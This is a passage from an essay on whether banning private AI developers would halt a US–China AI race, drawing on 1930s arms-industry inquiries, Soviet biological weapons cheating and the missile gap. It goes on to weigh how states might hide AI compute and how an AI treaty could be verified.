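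He was willing to talk to China, however. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that month, the United States announced an official dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Such talks could make a race less hostile, but they don't by themselves limit how fast either country develops AI.

Removing the companies would take away some of what drives the race. Nobody would pay for advertisements about a Chinese lead or ask for contracts to prevent one. The goal of building AGI first might also lose support in Washington, since it came largely from Silicon Valley and several of Trump's officials never believed in it.

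But American policy now gives China reasons to compete. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which tougher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, including around Taiwan. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls may also have spurred innovation by Chinese developers at least as much as they hindered it. If OpenAI closed, China would still be trying to replace American chips, and the Pentagon would still want AI at least as good as China's. Even if each government lost its main supplier or took it over, it would still have a reason to want the technology, so the race could well continue without the companies that promoted it.

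## What do earlier arms races show about private firms and states?

In the 1930s many Americans and Britons blamed arms makers for the First World War and for the new weapons that governments were starting to buy. The companies had grown rich on the war. Critics accused them of spreading fear of foreign enemies to win orders, much as critics now accuse AI companies of spreading fear of China. The United States and Britain both held official inquiries into whether the state should take over the industry.

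### What the Nye Committee found

The US Senate opened its investigation in September 1934 under Gerald Nye, a North Dakota Republican who opposed American involvement in foreign wars. Over 18 months the committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr., according to *Merchants of Death*, a short account by the Senate's historical office. Nye had promised in advance to show that war was "a matter of profit for the few".

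People mostly remember the committee for asking whether bankers and arms makers had drawn the United States into the First World War. But it concentrated on more recent events, especially wars in South America and the rearmament of Germany, as Shorten points out in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924*.

The seven senators on the Nye Committee (1936) unanimously found that nearly every American arms company they investigated had at times paid what amounted to bribes to foreign officials, and that some had also played neighbouring countries off against each other. Boeing's agent in China sold ten aircraft to the government in Canton and told the company that the sale was "quite a stimulant" to business with the rival government in Nanking. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of a shipyard in Maine asked a newspaper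 publisher to reprint a discredited story about the threat from Japan.

The senators also described how such sales could start a local arms race. After the war Chile bought a fleet from Vickers, the largest British arms maker, which alarmed Peru, Brazil and Argentina. The American company Electric Boat then sold submarines to Peru, although its president had written that the weapons would not ensure victory and were more likely to bring the conflict to a head. When Peru and Chile resumed diplomatic relations, the company's vice president complained of the State Department's "pernicious activities".

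Companies worked against disarmament too. An agent for the three largest American shipyards claimed credit for the failure of the 1927 Geneva naval conference, where an agreement could have cost the shipyards much of $54 million in cruiser orders. His claim is weak evidence that he caused the failure, since lobbyists have good reason to exaggerate their success, and Britain and the United States disagreed sharply about cruisers anyway.

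The committee did not find that arms makers had started any war by themselves, and it observed that wars rarely have a single cause. It also found that the government had helped the companies sell weapons abroad. The War Department encouraged them to export modern weapons so that they would still be in business when the next war came, and it considered this more important than protecting military secrets. American naval missions in Brazil and Peru also helped with sales. Some of the salesmanship that the senators condemned therefore served the state's purposes.

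### Why the senators disagreed about nationalisation

In the U.S. Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), Nye and three colleagues argued that the government should own enough factories to build all its warships and to make the guns, armour and ammunition that the army and navy needed in peacetime. They thought that companies could easily evade regulation, and that a government that tried to control companies' foreign sales would in effect be managing them and might as well own them. They also wanted to free the armed services from companies' pressure to place orders and help oppose disarmament.

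Much of their case was about money. Private shipyards had made profits of 22% to 37% on six cruisers, by their own figures, and preliminary studies suggested that the navy's yards could build a cruiser for about $2 million less. In wartime, the government had been unable to refuse the companies' prices. These are good reasons for a government to make its own weapons, but building cruisers for less money would not obviously reduce the number built.

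The other three senators thought nationalisation might even increase armament. Towns with state factories would press the government to keep them at full production, whatever the country's defence needs. Officials would have a reason to agree, because each weapon costs more when a factory makes fewer of them. If a gun factory costs $10 million a year to keep open, that adds $100,000 to the price of each gun when it makes 100 a year, and $10,000 when it makes 1,000. The majority replied that the government already made its own rifles and about half its warships, and that nobody in the services had complained of having too many.

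The majority's plan left out aircraft, even though that industry depended almost entirely on government orders and subsidies. The four senators thought aeroplanes and engines were still "rapidly developing arts", unlike the more standard products they wanted the state to make. By the same reasoning, they would probably have left frontier AI in private hands.

The Senate cut off the committee's funding early in 1936, after Nye suggested that the late President Woodrow Wilson had withheld information from Congress before the war. The proposal to nationalise the industry failed. Congress instead passed three neutrality acts in the mid-1930s, which restricted American dealings with countries at war, including arms sales.

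### Britain's royal commission

Britain's Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms sat in 1935 and 1936. More than 50 organisations, with over two million members in total, sent it submissions in favour of a ban on the private trade, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial*, a history by campaigners against arms sales. Former prime minister David Lloyd George and Christopher Addison, who had both run the Ministry of Munitions during the First World War, argued for a state monopoly. Sir Maurice Hankey, the secretary to the Cabinet, said a ban would be disastrous for the defence of the empire.

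When the Labour opposition proposed a ban on private arms manufacture in 1934, even its own speaker said that private makers were neither the only cause of war nor the biggest, according to Hansard's *Private manufacture of and trade in arms*.

The commission was much less critical of the industry than Nye had been. It was not persuaded that British companies had stirred up war scares or pushed Britain into buying more weapons. It knew of only one case, connected with the naval scare of 1909, in which a company had spread false reports about another country's forces. But it found that two firms had knowingly gone along with an offer of £50,000 to bribe a foreign head of state, though nobody paid the money.

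Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour MP who had given evidence to the commission, told the House of Commons in May 1937 that it had barely looked for wrongdoing. According to Hansard, he said that two of its members discovered the bribe by spending a few hours with one company's files. The commission itself said that it had not investigated the alleged abuses in detail. The Nye Committee had obtained companies' private letters, so the two inquiries may have reached different verdicts as much because of their methods as because British and American firms behaved differently.

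The commission unanimously opposed a state monopoly because a country needs far more weapons in war than in peace, and somebody has to maintain the extra factories and skilled workers in the meantime. Private companies did so with foreign orders and civilian work. Makers of car engines, for instance, could switch to aircraft engines. A complete takeover would therefore have had to include a good deal of ordinary industry, as The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) explained. The Trades Union Congress had also called a takeover impractical in an internal memorandum of June 1935, now in the archives of the University of Warwick.

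But the commission also thought that small remedies aimed at particular abuses would fail. It wanted a minister in charge of arms supply, limits on profits and closer control of exports. It also wanted state factories able to make every type of weapon, so that the government could check private prices against its own costs. It wanted the state to take over arms production completely in wartime and abolish private profit from it.

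The government accepted the argument against a state monopoly but rejected most of the commission's other proposals. British Official Wireless' *Partial Acceptance* reported in May 1937 that the government's concessions on exports included an end to open licences for military aircraft, bayonets, swords and lances. These licences had let companies export without asking permission for each sale. Noel-Baker calculated that ministers had accepted 1% of the commission's proposals. Britain was rearming by then, and it did not create a Ministry of Supply until 1939.

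### The naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the British government received reports that Germany was secretly ordering dreadnoughts, the new type of battleship that had made older ones obsolete, ahead of its published timetable. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 by the spring of 1912. It now thought 17 likely and 21 possible, while Britain would have only 18. The public demanded eight new ships at once, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Parliament eventually agreed, but Germany had only 10 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

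Many people blamed H. H. Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, which had invested in a plant for large guns but had few orders for it. From 1906 he warned the Admiralty that Krupp, Germany's main gun maker, was expanding, and in March 1909 he met the prime minister. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, published by Arming All Sides, presents that meeting as decisive.

In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the historian Seligmann uses the Admiralty's own papers to argue that Mulliner hardly mattered. The navy had known about Krupp's expansion since 1905, and a senior officer who read Mulliner's first letter wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". The news that Germany had placed orders early came mainly from the British naval attaché in Berlin. Sir Trevor Dawson then visited German shipyards for the Admiralty and, from outside the yard in Danzig,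 saw that work on a battleship had already begun. In March the head of the German navy, Admiral Tirpitz, admitted that he had promised two contracts early.

Seligmann's account is more convincing because it rests on what officials wrote at the time, but it doesn't fully clear the arms industry. Dawson was a senior manager at Vickers, which also stood to gain from more battleships, although Seligmann suggests that the Admiralty trusted him because he had been a naval officer. A private company therefore contributed to the scare, though largely with accurate information.

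The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. German yards still took at least three years to build a large warship, partly because one private group made almost all the armour and delivered it late, and the navy had no other supplier. Tirpitz said he had placed the orders early to get a better price, and one of the yards had wanted to avoid dismissing workers. British officials, who already distrusted Germany, saw these commercial decisions as part of a hostile plan. Because Germany was openly building a large fleet, they would probably have been alarmed even if Mulliner had kept quiet.

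### France takes over some of its arms makers

France went further than Britain or the United States. In August 1936 Léon Blum's left-wing government passed a law that allowed it to nationalise arms makers. It had made little use of the law by October, according to The Spectator's *The Arms Commission's Findings* (1936). A month later Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, told the Commons that France was going ahead with nationalisation and that Czechoslovakia was taking over the Skoda works, as Hansard records. Over the following months the French state took over several arms workshops, including some owned by Schneider and Renault. It also merged most of the country's aircraft builders into six companies under its control, but the main makers of aircraft engines stayed private.

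Nationalising part of its arms industry did not lead France to arm less. In September 1936, a few weeks after the law passed, the same government adopted a four-year rearmament programme worth 14 billion francs, more than the army had asked for. German troops had moved into the Rhineland in March, and Hitler had doubled the length of military service in August. Governments often nationalise arms makers when they expect to need more arms, so we can't conclude that nationalisation caused the increase. But taking profit out of part of the industry wasn't enough to prevent it.

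French aircraft production fell in 1937 and did not recover strongly until 1939. Historians disagree about how much of the delay nationalisation caused, since many of the factories were small and old-fashioned and the air force kept changing its orders. Nationalisation disrupted production at first, but the government also paid for new machinery, so both critics and supporters of the policy can find evidence in this period.

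### The Soviet Union and the nuclear race

The Soviet Union had no private arms makers, yet its leaders stirred up a war scare in 1927 by warning the public, after Britain broke off diplomatic relations, that an attack might be near. Many historians doubt that Stalin believed this, since the scare helped him discredit his rivals in the party and justify rapid industrialisation. Political leaders can evidently exaggerate a foreign threat for their own purposes, even when there are no private companies seeking arms orders.

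The real threats came later, after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Hitler took power in 1933. Western economists estimate that Soviet military spending rose from about 2% of national output in 1928 to around 15% in 1940. When Germany attacked in 1941, the Soviet Union had more than 20,000 tanks, several times as many as the invaders.

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. The table gives rounded warhead counts. The American figures come from declassified government records, and the Soviet ones are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who tracked nuclear arsenals for many years.

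| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 12,000 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 |

The United States, which used private contractors, built up its nuclear stockpile first, but the Soviet Union, which had none, ended up with the larger one. The US government owned the warheads and most of the factories that made them, and hired companies and universities to run the work, so even the American side was not a normal private industry. Du Pont built the first large plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, largely to avoid another accusation of profiteering after the Nye Committee had questioned it about its profits from explosives.

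Soviet weapons designers had no shareholders, but they competed for budgets, staff and prestige. In the late 1960s two design bureaus, led by Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, fought over who would supply the next generation of long-range missiles. The leadership settled the dispute by building both designs. The three senators who opposed Nye had predicted that state factories would create this sort of pressure. The Soviet state also ran a secret biological weapons programme without lobbying from any company.

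The Soviet case shows that a state can take part in an enormous arms race without private weapons makers of its own. It doesn't prove that the nuclear race would have been as large without private contractors anywhere, because the Soviet Union was trying to catch up with a rival that had them. If American companies pushed their government to build more weapons, they may have pushed Soviet numbers up too.

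### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Intelligence officials thought the Soviets might have 500 in the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961, new satellite photographs had led the officials to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had dozens.

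Private companies that built missiles and bombers welcomed the alarm and lobbied for orders. When President Eisenhower left office in January 1961, he warned of the influence of a "military-industrial complex", meaning both the armed forces and their suppliers. But most of the error came from governments. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of missiles he didn't have. American spy planes had photographed only part of his country, so officials filled the gaps with guesses about what Soviet factories could produce. The Admiralty had made the same mistake in 1909 when it estimated what German shipyards could build.

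The armed services also tended to make estimates that suited their own interests, even though they had no shareholders. In June 1961 the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, thought the Soviet Union had at least 120 launchers. The army and navy, which competed with the air force for money, thought the Soviets had only a few.

The Kennedy administration knew by the end of 1961 that the United States was ahead in missiles, but it still planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The air force had asked for many more. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. His explanation is somewhat self-serving, because he knew enough by late 1961 to order fewer missiles, although Congress and the air force would have fought him over it.

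### What drives an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, proposed the best-known mathematical model of an arms race between the world wars. In its simplest form, a country's arms spending, x, changes at the rate

ky − ax + g,

where y is its rival's spending. The number k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival, a measures how much the cost of its own weapons holds it back, and g is its standing hostility towards the rival. The rival follows the same rule. If the two countries are alike and a is greater than k, each one's spending settles at g/(a − k).

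If g is 10, a is 1 and k is 0.5, each country's spending settles at 20. If arms makers spread frightening stories about each side and raise k to 0.75, spending settles at 40. Removing the companies would halve it but would not end the rivalry, because the two countries would still fear and dislike each other. If k reaches 1 or more, spending rises without limit, and removing the companies might then stabilize it. Companies could therefore greatly intensify a race they did not start, but nobody has measured how much they add to k.

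Political scientists disagree about how much of an arms race is explained by states reacting to each other. Many see fear between states as the main cause. In what they call the security dilemma, a country arms to protect itself, and its neighbour arms in turn because it can't be sure the weapons are defensive. On this view, banning private arms makers would remove only one source of the fear.

Others think the pressure comes from inside each country. Statistical studies in the 1970s often found that a government's previous military budget predicted its next one better than its rival's spending did. James Kurth, an American political scientist, noticed in the early 1970s that aerospace companies tended to receive a new contract as an old one ran out, which kept their production lines open. This could mean that suppliers drive spending, or that the government wanted to preserve its industrial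 base, as the War Department did when it encouraged exports.

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista found that new American weapons tended to begin with scientists, contractors and officers who promoted an idea until the government adopted it. In the Soviet Union, where the system discouraged initiative from below, new weapons more often began with an order from the top, frequently in response to something the Americans had done. If he is right, removing private developers might slow the invention of new weapons more than the copying of existing ones, though many of the American promoters worked in government laboratories or in the military.

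*The British military-industrial complex in history* (Edgerton, 2008) criticises the campaigners of the 1930s who believed that companies were corrupting otherwise peaceful governments. It argues that they paid too little attention to the weapons the British state was already making itself. For much of the twentieth century, state factories produced most of the country's small arms and many of its explosives and heavy guns. Edgerton also argues that aviation, radio and nuclear power were largely military technologies that would probably not have existed without competition between states. He therefore sees governments, rather than companies, as the driving force.

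These cases suggest that states will race without private arms makers, and that private makers can make a race worse. The evidence for the first claim is stronger, because the Soviet Union did race without private companies, while nobody can observe how the American or British government would have behaved if its suppliers had never lobbied.

### How far AI resembles the arms trade

Armaments made up 69% of the business of the main Vickers arms company and nearly all the business of its aircraft subsidiaries, according to figures Noel-Baker read to the Commons. Only governments buy battleships, whereas AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public. AI companies could grow rich even if no country feared another, so they have less need than Vickers did to encourage that fear.

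Companies that sell mainly to civilians still face the temptation. The Nye Committee found that many of the largest American military suppliers, including General Electric, General Motors and du Pont, were such companies, yet du Pont's representatives worked to defeat restrictions on arms exports. A company will lobby for a profitable sideline. Warnings about a foreign rival can also help it with civilian matters such as regulation, as OpenAI's requests to the White House showed.

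The civilian market also makes AI companies harder for governments to stop. At the Washington conference of 1922, the main naval powers ended a naval race by agreeing to limit their battleships. They did not have to nationalise the shipyards, because the shipyards had no other customers for battleships. If governments stopped buying AI, OpenAI and Google would keep developing it with their other revenue. American companies spend many times more on AI than the federal government does. An agreement between states to slow down would therefore have to restrict civilian development as well as military orders.

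AI companies probably matter more than the history of the arms trade suggests. Arms makers mostly competed for orders that governments had already decided to place, whereas AI companies decide what to build and raise the money themselves, and governments have often reacted to what they produced. Removing AI companies could therefore reduce AI work much more than nationalising Schneider's workshops reduced French armament, at least until states replaced the lost funding.

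The danger from AI also differs from that of earlier weapons. A dreadnought posed no threat until a government chose to use it, so the question in the 1930s was whether companies made war more likely. Developing AI could itself lead to loss of control, even if a single company did the work in a peaceful world. Earlier arms races can therefore help us judge whether states would keep racing, but they offer little help in judging how dangerous a company would be without a race.

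Governments would also find a false alarm about AI harder to correct. The naval scare faded as people counted the ships Germany finished, and satellites settled the argument over the missile gap by photographing the places where launchers would have been. A photograph of a data centre shows roughly how much electricity and cooling it uses, but not what its models can do. A company or ministry that exaggerated a rival's progress in AI might go uncorrected for years.

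## If private development were banned, would states continue in secret?

Many people expect that if private AI development were banned, governments would continue it in secret. They argue that governments want advanced AI, above all for war and spying, and don't trust their rivals to give it up. Governments can also hide the work, because outsiders can see very little of what goes on inside a data centre. On this view, the public would lose even the partial view companies now give it of the most dangerous systems.

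How much a government would have to hide depends on whom the ban covers. If it covered only companies, a government could legally build its own models and would need secrecy only to keep its results from rivals. It would have to hide the whole programme only if it had also promised to stop. The Soviet Union promised to give up biological weapons but secretly kept developing them on an enormous scale.

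Some state would probably try to cheat on almost any ban. But a hidden programme might not be able to match the pace of today's companies, and a small, slow one would be much less dangerous.

### The Soviet programme that grew after the ban

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would end its biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators then cut a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections from the British draft. Countries began signing the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

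A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. The new work relied on genetic engineering. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health each ran part of it, as did Biopreparat, a new organisation that looked from outside like a civilian drug company. Together they had 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

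In the 1999 article *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker put the staff of the Soviet bioweapons program at about 70,000. Some 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. These numbers come from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992. Russia keeps the archives closed, so outsiders can't check his numbers.

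The results were modest for an effort of that size. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents as weapons, according to Leitenberg, but its stockpiles held only ordinary strains, and its bombers and sprayers could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. Still, its standby factories could have made thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

The programme stayed largely hidden for about 17 years after the treaty. A history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes American intelligence on it in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions but did not settle them. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme.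 Alibek confirmed much of his account three years later.

Exposure did not end the programme. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, although records from his ruling committee show that he knew. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it, but he left the officers who had run it in their jobs. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visitors, but let the talks on how to do so drag on until they collapsed in 1996. Foreigners got into the Biopreparat sites because the United States and the European Union were paying to convert them to civilian work. The three main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

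### Why Moscow cheated

The Soviet documents on the decision remain secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) therefore relies heavily on interviews with scientists who worked in the programme, most of whom knew little about their leaders' thinking.

Distrust seems to have been a large part of why the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme. The United States let foreign journalists watch it destroy its weapons, and in August 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation a former weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre. The Soviet health minister complained of the visit's "superficiality". Soviet security officers told the programme's scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons. In one version of this story, the US government had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to private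 companies and universities.

If a ban on private AI closed companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, rival states would wonder whether the companies' staff and chips had gone to the Pentagon.

Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet suspicions by using a double agent to send Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the false reports did not affect the decision to cheat. In their earlier book, he and Zilinskas were less sure, and suggested that the reports might have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held.

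Scientific ambition also played a part. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, feared the country was falling far behind in modern biology. Promising weapons was the quickest way to get it funded. The party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, he reportedly said, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed saw Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential advocate. AI researchers who lost their jobs to a ban would have a similar reason to tell defence ministries what they could build.

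The Soviet Union could probably sign the Biological Weapons Convention and cheat so freely because the treaty had no inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why biology is so hard to inspect. The same fermentation tank can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Governments later tried to add inspections, but they disagreed about commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and the treaty still has no standing system of verification.

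However, an inspection clause might have prevented a treaty rather than made the Soviet Union comply with one. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

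### States that stopped, and states that let inspectors in

A state that gives up a weapons programme doesn't always continue it in secret. The United States gave up its biological weapons before there was a treaty and without any right to inspect other countries. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small store of shellfish toxin against the president's orders, but in two decades Soviet intelligence never found a continuing American programme.

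The United States gave up fairly little when it renounced biological weapons, since it had decided they had little military use and it had thousands of nuclear weapons. Few governments think AI has little military use. The American decision is therefore weak evidence that states would give up a technology they badly want.

Governments did want nuclear weapons badly, which makes those weapons a better test of whether inspections work. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, count a government's enriched uranium and plutonium and compare the amounts with its records. Every bomb needs one or the other, so inspectors don't have to guess what the government intends. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. Enriched uranium and plutonium are radioactive and take large industrial plants to produce, whereas Tucker points out that a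 thumbnail-sized vial of anthrax spores gives off no telltale radiation.

The IAEA's record is mixed. Iraq pursued a bomb at undeclared sites in the 1980s, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then obtained wider powers to look for such sites. In 1992, within months of its first inspections in North Korea, it found that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration. But inspectors could only report the cheating, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and let the agency check its records.

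Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Inspections are part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of building a bomb.

The main nuclear treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their weapons, so most inspections under it fall on weaker countries. An AI treaty would have to bind the strongest countries. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is a precedent, since American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases under it.

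### How much of a secret AI programme could outsiders see?

Daley places AI somewhere between missiles and biology. A large data centre is a fixed industrial site, like a missile silo, and uses a great deal of power. But it can do both harmless and forbidden work with the same equipment, as a fermentation tank can.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many advanced AI chips could be hidden. Of about 20.2 million worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for.

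A million H100s would be almost as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. It's very unlikely that one government secretly holds all the missing chips, but the number is a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden programme. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The large data centres that Epoch AI has documented hold about 15% of the world's chips, although Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources.

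Satellites can help find the rest. They reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller ones look much like other buildings. This limit comes from a single public study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not consider governments trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

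A site at the satellite limit would be very small by current standards. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. A hidden site with 10 megawatts would have about 1% of that. With the same kind of chips, it would need almost 24 years to complete a training run that took Colossus 2 three months. A site ten times larger would still need more than two years.

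### Why the reassurance may not last

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI, says that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs $73. The cost has fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

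If compute needs for the largest models fell at that rate, then in about five years a site with 1% of Colossus 2's power could do what takes all of Colossus 2 today. That may be too pessimistic, because GPT-2 was a very small model and some of the saving comes from better chips, which a hidden programme might be unable to get.

The rate also depends on the ban, because company researchers discover many of the savings. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a treaty making frontier research a crime would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A ban that applied only to companies would presumably slow progress less, since governments could hire the companies' researchers.

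Small experiments would be very hard to police. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, so somebody eventually has to try them on more chips. Scher therefore wants limits on both chips and research, because either could substitute for the other.

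### What a secret programme would have to do without

A covert AI programme could not multiply its chips the way the Soviet Union could grow as much anthrax as it liked from a tiny sample. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the equipment and memory they need, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for these chips today. The programme would therefore have to use existing chips or divert new ones from known factories.

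A government that had just closed its AI companies would have plenty of chips on its territory. If it used them in secret, the owners and buildings would be familiar, and only the work inside would be hidden. Similarly, outsiders knew of many of Biopreparat's institutes but not what they were for.

Money would limit a large secret programme far more than a small one. The first Colossus cost about $35,000 a chip, including everything around it. At that price, a site with 10,000 chips would cost $350 million, which a rich country's defence ministry could easily hide in its budget. Working at the frontier would cost far more. In 2025, the big American technology companies spent roughly four times the entire 2024 US intelligence budget on AI infrastructure. They expect to recover that money from customers, but a secret laboratory would have none, so taxpayers would have to cover the full cost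 without being told what it was for.

A secret project would also need people whose absence others might notice. Scher thinks that at most tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The United States hid the Manhattan Project from its own public even though it employed more than 100,000 people, but Soviet spies soon infiltrated it.

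Staff can also reveal a secret programme, as Pasechnik did. Suppose each person in a programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any year. A programme with 5,000 people would almost certainly be exposed within a year, whereas one with 100 people would have about a 10% chance. Biopreparat stayed secret for a long time, which suggests that the chance per person can be far lower in a police state.

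A secret programme may need fewer and fewer people, because companies are automating more of their AI research. Scher expects AI systems to do much of this research by the time any treaty takes effect. A future programme might therefore have a small, carefully chosen staff, with fewer people who could defect.

### How governments could check on each other

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop developing superintelligence, have studied how to police a treaty when wealthy states are determined to cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Governments would declare the chips they already had, and inspectors would count them. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a registered site,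 so that fewer went missing.

Inspectors would then have to check what the registered chips were doing. One method is to account for the chips' time, much as an auditor accounts for money. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 7 million of them were used, only 200,000 remain, too few for a forbidden training run needing a million chip-hours to have taken place there that month. Inspectors would still have to add up the unexplained hours across all of a country's sites and over time. They might rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to confirm it without seeing a rival's secrets.

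Most of the technology for checking compliance isn't ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six ways to check. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, which would record their power use or the data passing between them. A state could probably get around all three until engineers have done much more work. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Governments could start on those quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that frightens its employees.

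In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including a rapid fall in the compute that a dangerous model needs.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models need less compute, the search for undeclared chips will fail first. Inspectors could still easily monitor the chips they already know about, however little compute a dangerous model needs. The analysis covers only what is technically possible, not whether the US and China would trust each other's reports or punish a violation.

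Daley doubts that better technology will solve the political problem. Records that prove a data centre obeyed the rules may also show a rival how fast a country can train models and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will restrict access, which makes the other side more doubtful and leads it to demand more. Improved monitoring can make this worse, because AI can extract more secrets from the same records. Inspectors also can't undo the work if they discover a forbidden model after its developers have trained and copied it.

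Verification doesn't have to remove all doubt. In the last version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's two-country game, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Inspections that caught most large violations might be enough to give both countries that much confidence.

### Banning the companies or banning the technology

Several of the best-known campaigners for a ban don't want governments to take over the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain on its website, in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, that the treaties they want would also forbid governments to build superintelligence. They think this would intrude little on ordinary people as long as cutting-edge AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips.

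Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, which they call "unilateral disarmament". Companies could move abroad or find ways to do more with the data centres they have, and China would have no reason to stop. They favour an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that none has to go first. Members would monitor each other and punish cheats, starting with measures such as export controls and sanctions. Leahy and Alfour also say countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence. The threat of such a response might deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation could start a war.

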